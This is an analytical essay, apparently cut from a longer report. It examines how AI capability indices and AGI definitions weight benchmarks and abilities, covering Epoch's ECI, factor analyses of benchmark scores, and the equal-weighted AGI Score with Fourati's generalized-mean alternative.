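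Raji and colleagues wrote about benchmarks such as ImageNet, which tests whether a system can name what is in a photograph, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers had come to treat high scores on them as progress toward general abilities in vision and language. But any dataset is finite and built by particular people in a particular setting, so it can't represent everything a general system might face. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmark makers to test specific abilities and say which ones.

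A finite set of tasks can be enough for a benchmark. A poll of a thousand people can estimate the views of a whole country because the pollster knows who lives there and can choose people at random. A benchmark of a thousand tasks could estimate performance on millions of others in the same way, but nobody has a list of all tasks to draw from or an agreed rule for how often each kind should come up. The argument of Raji and colleagues is strong because the population of tasks is undefined, and adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't define it.

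In 2021, developers often trained a separate system for each benchmark, whereas the same model can now take every test in an index. A high score across nine varied tests is better evidence of breadth than a high score on ImageNet was, but it is still unclear how much each test should count.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to answer it without a fixed list of tasks. They argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure "intelligence" and measure generality instead. As a first definition, they take a model's average performance over tasks drawn from an environment:

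E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. New tasks can be added at any time, but Q still determines how much each task counts, as the mix of questions does in an ordinary benchmark.

Dhar and colleagues accept that a plain average "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks". To fix this, they sort tasks by difficulty and look at how a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder. They define the model's generality as one divided by the spread of its successes over the range of difficulty. A model that solves the easy tasks and then declines cleanly counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered.

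Sorting tasks by difficulty still leaves a choice about how to mix different kinds of task. If a model solves 80 percent of mathematics problems and 20 percent of long tasks at the same level of difficulty, its success rate at that level is 50 percent when the two kinds are equally common and 74 percent when nine in ten are mathematics problems. The measure also gives odd results when used alone. By its formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is more general than a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2, because the first model's successes are less spread out. The formula may reasonably describe how predictable a model is, but it can't serve as a measure of progress.

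Roitblat also objects that, even with a perfect sample, a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. A method that works on only one test can get the same score as a method that works on many, so evaluators can't infer generality from success alone. Testing on unfamiliar tasks can reduce this problem, but evaluators again have to decide which ones matter.

### If all abilities rise together

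Defenders of a single score can reply that all this matters only if systems can improve at some abilities without improving at others. There is evidence that benchmark scores tend to rise together, which is the best reason to think an index can be useful even if nobody has justified its weights.

How well the reply works depends on the claim. A ranking is independent of the weights only if each model dominates the next one down. A trend is independent of them only if the abilities also improve in fixed proportion, so that the models lie on a straight line in capability space. Suppose long tasks gain 1 point whenever mathematics gains 3. If mathematics rises by 30 points one year and 10 the next, long tasks rise by 10 and then by about 3.3. Every weighted score then gains three times as much in the first year as in the second, so the slowdown is the same whatever the weights.

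A high correlation is a much weaker condition. In the three-model example, the correlation between mathematics and long tasks is about 0.77 and both abilities improve every year, but the weights still determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The reply also has to cover abilities that the index leaves out. Scores on tests that share a format or a subject may rise together without providing any evidence about learning on the job. Vaintrob similarly suggests that, because benchmarks resemble one another, twenty that show the same trend may be worth only about three independent observations.

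Dhar and colleagues offer some evidence that models with more of one ability don't always have more of another. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a higher score on one often didn't go with a higher rating on the other. This is weaker evidence about ability than it looks, since voters may reward style as well as competence.

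GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are a cleaner comparison, because they are successive models from one company and Artificial Analysis ran both on the same tests. Astra, the newer model, was better on most of them, often by a lot. When it didn't answer a factual question correctly, it made up an answer 51 percent of the time, against 92 percent for Sol. But it scored about 45 points lower on the rating scale for GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and its business documents were less well presented. It also scored lower on one of the company's separate coding tests, with 68 percent against Sol's 72. A buyer who cared enough about those tasks could therefore prefer Sol.

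Such reversals matter a great deal when judging whether AI improved more this year than last, because that depends on the size of steps like the one from Sol to Astra. They would hardly affect a comparison between Astra and a model from 2023, since the gap is so large on nearly everything.

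## Can the dimension be found in the pattern of scores?

If scores on different tests tend to rise together, perhaps nobody has to choose the weights. A statistician could look for the single direction through capability space that accounts for most of the shared pattern, and take the weights from that. Psychologists have done this with people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains why. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI models, using benchmarks in place of intelligence tests.

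### The common factor

A common factor is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that statisticians infer from the correlations between tests. In the simplest version there is only one factor, and a model's score on test *j*, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the spread is 1, is

z_j = λ_j f + e_j

Here f is the model's level of the factor, which is the same for every test. The loading λ_j is how strongly test *j* reflects the factor, and e_j is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the e_j terms are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

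Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science, multiplied in pairs, reproduce all three correlations. Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this fit isn't yet evidence of anything. But twelve tests have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so if one factor fits them well, the scores do follow a simple pattern.

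Principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. A component can include variation specific to one test, whereas a factor reflects only the variation that tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have never taken most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. To compare models that took different tests, it uses an item response model, which predicts a score from the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. Education researchers developed such models to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is

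score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b* on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The slope α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, about 145 on the index. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

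Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is 0. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88 percent on the easy test, so its capability is about 2. The middle model also scores 50 percent on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is about 2. A new model scores 88 percent on the hard test, so its capability is about 4. The old and new models have no test in common, but we can now say that their capabilities differ by about 4. In practice nobody knows any of these values beforehand, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by looking for values that fit the scores.

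The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. The Rosetta Stone paper fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. Fixing the zero and unit doesn't settle whether a ten-point gain means equal progress everywhere on the scale.

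All of this assumes that one number can neatly describe what a model can do, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says "is of course not the case". The researchers made the assumption anyway because it was the simplest one and they wanted to see whether the results would be informative. If the assumption is badly wrong, the links in the chain fail too. In the example above, the arithmetic would still put the new model at 4 even if the easy test measured recall and the hard one measured planning.

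### Weights from the fit

Epoch AI does not specify how much each benchmark counts toward the index, but it explains that benchmarks carrying "the most signal" get more weight. Under the formula, this roughly means that a benchmark has more influence on a model's estimated capability if its slope is steep, its results contain little noise and the model scores near 50 percent on it. The influence grows with the square of the slope. For a model near the shared difficulty of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, ARC-AGI therefore counts about seven times as much as WeirdML if the two are equally noisy.

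A steep slope mostly means that a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a short stretch of the scale. It isn't evidence that the ability being tested matters. A benchmark maker could raise a test's weight in the index by cutting its easiest and hardest tasks, without changing its subject.

The weights also vary along the scale. A benchmark has about a thirteenth as much influence on the position of a model expected to score 98 percent as on that of a model expected to score 50 percent. Old models therefore get their positions mainly from old tests, and new models from new ones. This is how the index avoids saturation, but it also means that the ECI doesn't weight abilities the same way across the whole scale. That does no harm if language puzzles and research mathematics measure the same capability. Otherwise,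 what the index measures changes along the scale, and the single line on the chart won't show it.

The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, because the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions.

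### Evidence for one factor

The single number predicts a lot. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 25, 71 percent. The ECI's basic method also produces numbers that correlate well with the time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete. But some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing real software, as did Gemini models on a test that uses images.

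Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank models. For a typical pair of benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only somewhat higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding (0.79), than for two in different categories (0.68). Epoch warns that these numbers depend on which models were tested. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, which raises the correlation.

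Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The largest component captured about half of the variation. The benchmarks it drew on heavily all had positive weights, most of them similar in size, so it looks like general capability. The next component was only borderline significant. It favoured models that were good at computer tasks but bad at vision and, oddly, at advanced mathematics. The analyst couldn't explain this pattern until a colleague recognised it as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

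Even the figure of a half is somewhat uncertain, because many scores were missing. The analysis filled each gap using the five most similar entries in the data, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Earlier studies had found the same broad pattern in older models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, with a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had expected this pattern because human test scores show it too.

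*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the same public leaderboard but covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, from working out dates to detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation. Models with more parameters, the values set during training, tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is a stand-in for size. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

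This may not make the factor illusory. Developers make models more capable partly by making them bigger, so a real capability would also rise with size. Kearns's 72 percent also comes from a version of his analysis in which scores rise in a straight line with ability. When he used an S-shaped curve instead, he found two factors of similar size rather than one dominant factor, with 41 and about 37 percent of the shared variation. This happened whether or not he included model size, so the shape of the curve seems to matter more here than size.

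*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the common factor is weakening. It applies principal component analysis to scores on four benchmarks for successive generations of models. The largest component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The decline may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. The earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the change statistically. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by the later period, and when every model scores in the nineties, small chance differences can change the ranking and weaken the correlations.

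### One factor, three or eight

Researchers who agree that scores rise together still disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models and labelled them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues used three components because that number gave the best predictions, although the largest alone accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. Zhu reports that a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues found eight factors.

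| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers set the number | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Best predictions | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variation | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule | 1 |

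The rules in the table use different thresholds for keeping a factor. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test would. With 44 tests, a few similar ones can easily produce such a factor. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in the random data. With thousands of models, chance patterns are small, so this method can detect weaker factors.

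Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers on the same data. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both keep one factor in Zhu's data, but a standard statistical criterion that trades accuracy against complexity selects four. A large first factor also doesn't rule out smaller ones. Kearns kept five factors in an analysis where one accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation. The number of abilities AI models have therefore depends on how small an ability can be and still count.

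### Two tests that disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks modelled on paid work measure anything that a general index misses. The data came from Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, with tasks such as office work and banking procedures. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the pass marks before running the analysis.

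In a structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu's rule kept a single factor for the whole set, both before and after adjusting for release date. The paper's headline figure, that the first factor accounts for 74.5 percent of the common variation, comes from an analysis that extracted three factors, though no rule in the plan supported three. With only one factor, the share would have been 100 percent by definition.

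Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The gain was small, but its uncertainty interval excluded zero, so by this test a single index misses some information that helps predict these scores.

Both results can be right, because the structural test requires a pattern large enough to count as a factor, while the predictive test only requires that the extra detail improve predictions. The small sample, which Zhu also cites, can't be the whole explanation for the structural result. With unlimited data, the threshold for a second factor would fall from 1.57 to about 1, but the second factor in Zhu's data reached only 0.91.

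Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the index did, so what the index misses doesn't seem to be specifically economic. The gain disappeared when Zhu switched to prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still used as predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test of whether academic benchmarks can stand in for economic ones.

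Release date complicates all of these findings. Height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all rise between the ages of five and fifteen, so a factor analysis of children in that range would find a strong common factor that reflects their age. Taller ten-year-olds wouldn't necessarily know more words than shorter ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty interval for that change ran from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5. A factor that gets much of its strength from comparisons between old and new models may therefore be a poor guide for choosing between two models released in the same month.

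### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce a real, strong common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all those tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

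Benchmark scores would look much the same whether abilities improve one another or are developed separately. Suppose a developer doubles its budget for each new model and always divides the money equally among ten unrelated abilities. All ten scores would rise together, and an analyst would find a strong common factor that reflected the budget, even though no ability had helped any other.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. More recent theories suggest that abilities help one another develop. Either explanation could account for the pattern without a single capacity. Language models' scores could also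 correlate because most of the models learn from much the same internet text.

The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch's analyst takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though that data might still produce broad improvements.

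Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, whose questions have not leaked into training, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. A strong correlation would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look less connected than they are. A developer could test the connection more directly by training copies of one model, each on a different skill, and measuring how their other skills change.

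The answer matters for forecasting because a rise in the index would be a reason to expect improvement on untested tasks in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world we should expect improvement only where developers keep paying for it.

### What a factor leaves open

Even a deep common factor would depend on which tests and models were included. Suppose ability in mathematics and ability on long tasks correlate at 0.5 and vary by the same amount across models. One team builds a suite from three mathematics tests and one test of long tasks, and another team uses one mathematics test and three tests of long tasks. If each test measures its ability perfectly, both teams find a dominant component that accounts for 83 percent of the variation in scores. But mathematics has 82 percent of the weight in the first team's component and 18 percent in the second's.

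Hypothetical system A scores 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, while system B scores 50 and 60. A wins by 69 to 52 on the mathematics-heavy suite, and B wins by 58 to 31 on the other. Each team could truthfully say that its weights came from the data. But the method exaggerates the effect of each team's choice of tests, since a plain average would have given the majority subject only 75 percent of the weight.

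The factor also depends on which models are sampled. If they all do equally well or equally badly at something, their scores don't vary, and that ability gets no weight however important it is. For instance, if no current model could learn a job over several months, a test of that would correlate with no other test, and it would influence the factor only once some models began to succeed. This is a serious problem for measuring the distance to AGI, because the abilities that all current systems lack matter most for that.

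The common factor is a sensible choice for at least one purpose: predicting how a model will do on a new test that resembles the old ones. Someone who adopts it for that reason has stated a target and can check the predictions, as Zhu did. The factor is harder to justify as a measure of what AI ought to be able to do. Epoch also publishes separate indices for narrower questions about software engineering and mathematics.

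### Adding people to the sample

The studies above compare AI models only with one another. A measure of progress toward human-level ability also has to place people on the scale, and a single axis can't do this for all the existing tests. If the same people beat a model on abstract puzzles but lose to it on graduate-level science questions, the ECI formula requires their capability to be both higher and lower than the model's, whatever difficulties and positive slopes are chosen for the tests.

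A 2026 extension of the ECI with human baselines ran into this problem. It could fit people and models on one axis only after removing eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then restored those benchmarks and scored every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four loadings, which measure how much it draws on each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers include nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts.

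The builders named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Probably above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long software tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
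| Legacy question answering | Older tests, now mostly saturated | Below people, but nobody has run the key tests on recent models |

Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did. The builders are cautious about the science result because they think these tests measure broad recall more than the ability to do research.

However, the scores alone didn't determine the axes. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, or about six scores per test-taker. When the builders ran the calculation repeatedly with no further assumptions, different runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed after the builders required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. All the runs found the same four axes only after the builders also assumed that each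 new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the axes therefore depend partly on the builders' beliefs about people and AI companies.

Even then, the ten runs produced two solutions. Six gave the comparisons in the table. The other four used the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human tiers differently, mostly by ranking people lower on agentic capabilities. In those runs, AI will soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks, but the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

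## Can human cognitive abilities supply the dimensions, and should they be added up?

Factor analysis of AI scores can't detect an ability that every current model lacks. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the list of abilities from human psychology before testing any model, so that an ability counts even if all models score zero on it. Two groups have proposed measuring progress toward AGI this way, but their lists differ, and they disagree about whether to add the scores together.

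### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The paper starts from people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over a century through factor analyses of many kinds of cognitive test. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Since about 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed it, openly or implicitly.

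Hendrycks and colleagues turn the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI Score".

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
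| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
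| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and another is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero on storing new memories.

The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. The drawback, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two graders can arrive at different percentages. They say that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than a college degree. A typical graduate might therefore score well below 100, and GPT-5's 57 percent is not a percentage of any measured human score.

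In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues were still showing scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, although GPT-5 was by then a year old. People have made much bigger claims about newer models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

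### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's successor to its Levels of AGI. Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

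Their evidence comes from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, as well as tests. This is an advantage over a list that relies mainly on factor analysis, which picks out abilities in which people differ. Almost every adult can find a cup in a cluttered kitchen, so psychologists would learn little about who is more intelligent by testing this ability. But an AI system may lack it. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers look for skills that set candidates apart and take basic human abilities for granted, which they can't safely do with AI.

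| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three abilities | One faculty, with learning as another |
| Mathematics | One ability | No faculty of its own |
| Attention and metacognition | No ability of their own | Two faculties |
| Social understanding | Spread over several abilities | One faculty |
| Speed | One ability | Measured separately |
| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation |
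| Human standard | A well-educated adult who has mastered the list | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Result | A total, with the ten scores behind it | Ten separate scores |

Some of these differences have stated reasons. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors.

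DeepMind plans to give AI systems and people the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Test makers would keep the questions secret, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the results. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of people it beats. Burnell and colleagues present the human sample as a remedy for earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which they think lack robust comparisons with human performance.

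A system just above the median on all ten faculties is at least as good at everything as a person only if that person is below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, that would be true of about one person in 1,024. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were in the bottom half on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people tested, which is too generous if "match" means being at least as good as those people at everything. The 99th percentile on every faculty is a much safer standard, because at most 10 percent of people could then beat the system on any faculty.

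DeepMind still lacks many of the tests it needs. Good ones exist for parts of perception and problem solving, but there are large gaps elsewhere. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to fill the five largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests and try them on leading models. The prizes totaled $200,000, and DeepMind planned to announce the winners on 1 June. A sample of people would still have to take the winning tests before anyone could draw a profile from them.

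### Why ten percent each?

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from CHC theory, but the theory doesn't specify how much each ability should count toward AGI. They could have given more weight to the abilities that most strongly reflect the general factor at the top of the theory's hierarchy. Instead, they weighted all the abilities equally to "prioritize breadth", and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

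GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it ranks higher under any sensible weights. But its total score depends on the weights. It would score 50 percent if the three memory abilities counted double, and about 66 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double instead.

Equal weighting also makes the total depend on how finely the list divides each ability. Suppose the list treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. GPT-5 scores 0 percent on storage and 40 percent on retrieval, so it would score 20 percent on the combined ability. Its average over nine abilities would then be 61 percent instead of 57, with no change in the model. Memory abilities make up three-tenths of the AGI Score, but they would make up one-tenth of an equally weighted average of the faculties on DeepMind's list, or two-tenths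 if we include learning.

The makers also weighted each part of an ability, and some of these weights are hard to defend. Planning counts for 1 percent of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which the example task tests by having the system draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. Working out an unstated rule from feedback also counts for 1 percent, although many researchers would put this kind of adaptation near the centre of general intelligence.

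The weights also affect how to interpret the rise from 27 to 57 percent. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Seven came from reasoning, and none from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Someone who expects memory to be the last obstacle to AGI could accept every score in the table and still think the rise is little help in predicting how much longer AGI will take.

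### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

When scores are added together, enough strength in one ability can always make up for weakness in another, whatever positive weights are used. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent in total and zero on storing memories, and they compare such a system to a person with amnesia. They warn that the total "could be misleading" and recommend reporting the ten separate scores with it. They also liken a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. If that comparison is right, a plain average is the wrong way to combine the scores.

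Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a generalized mean:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores on *n* abilities, and the exponent *p* determines how far strengths offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18.

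GPT-5's scores, as fractions of the marks available for each ability, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable level of competence. The table compares that choice with a larger replacement, 0.01.

| Exponent *p* | Zero replaced by 0.01 (%) | Zero replaced by 0.000001 (%) | Fourati's figures (%) |
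|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 39 | 15 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 36 | 23 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a total of 58 percent for GPT-5, but the ability scores in his appendix average 57, which explains the small differences in the last column. His preferred summary is the bottom row, the area under the curve of M_p divided by the width of the range. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

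The choice of replacement matters far more than that one-point difference. It changes GPT-5's geometric mean from 39 to 15 percent, and nothing in the data favours either value. Hendrycks and colleagues award marks in whole percentage points, so the smallest step on any ability is a tenth of its marks. Nobody using their scores could tell a system with 0.01 of human memory storage from one with 0.000001. (In Fourati's printed formula, scores run from 0 to 100, which would make the replacement smaller still and the geometric mean about 10 percent. His results fit scores that run from 0 to 1.)

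Applying the strict mean to the parts of each of the ten abilities also changes the result. Fourati shows that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 percent when he combines its parts with a weighted geometric mean, and he takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated. But the same rule gives strange results for people. Someone who understands speech perfectly, speaks well and has a good ear for music, but can't keep a beat, would get about 25 percent for auditory processing.

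Fourati also compares his results with other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, one version of GPT-5 solved about 18 percent and another about 10, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This only weakly supports the 24 percent figure, because it and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things. If the puzzles had been harder, GPT-5 would have solved fewer of them without being any less general.

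The better argument for a low exponent is that some weaknesses limit all of a model's other abilities. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that its memory storage score is 0.3 instead of 0. The arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 60 percent, while the geometric mean, with his replacement for zero, rises from 15 to 54 percent. If a model that remembers last week's work can do many jobs that GPT-5 can't, the geometric mean may reflect the improvement more accurately.

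But AI developers already offset weaknesses with strengths. Models that can't store new memories can read very long inputs, so a user can supply a whole codebase each time. Models that recall facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness, since rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks on long projects, but it also implies that the workarounds succeed on shorter tasks. How far strengths make up for weaknesses therefore depends on the task, and a single exponent can't be right for both a five-minute question and a month of work.

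Fourati says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and he suggests reporting the arithmetic mean beside his own measure. His curve is useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the exponent. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 at every exponent, so anyone who accepts the ten scores can rank the two models without first deciding how strict the measure should be. But the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI holds only for exponents near the top of the range.

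### Do human tests measure the same thing in AI?

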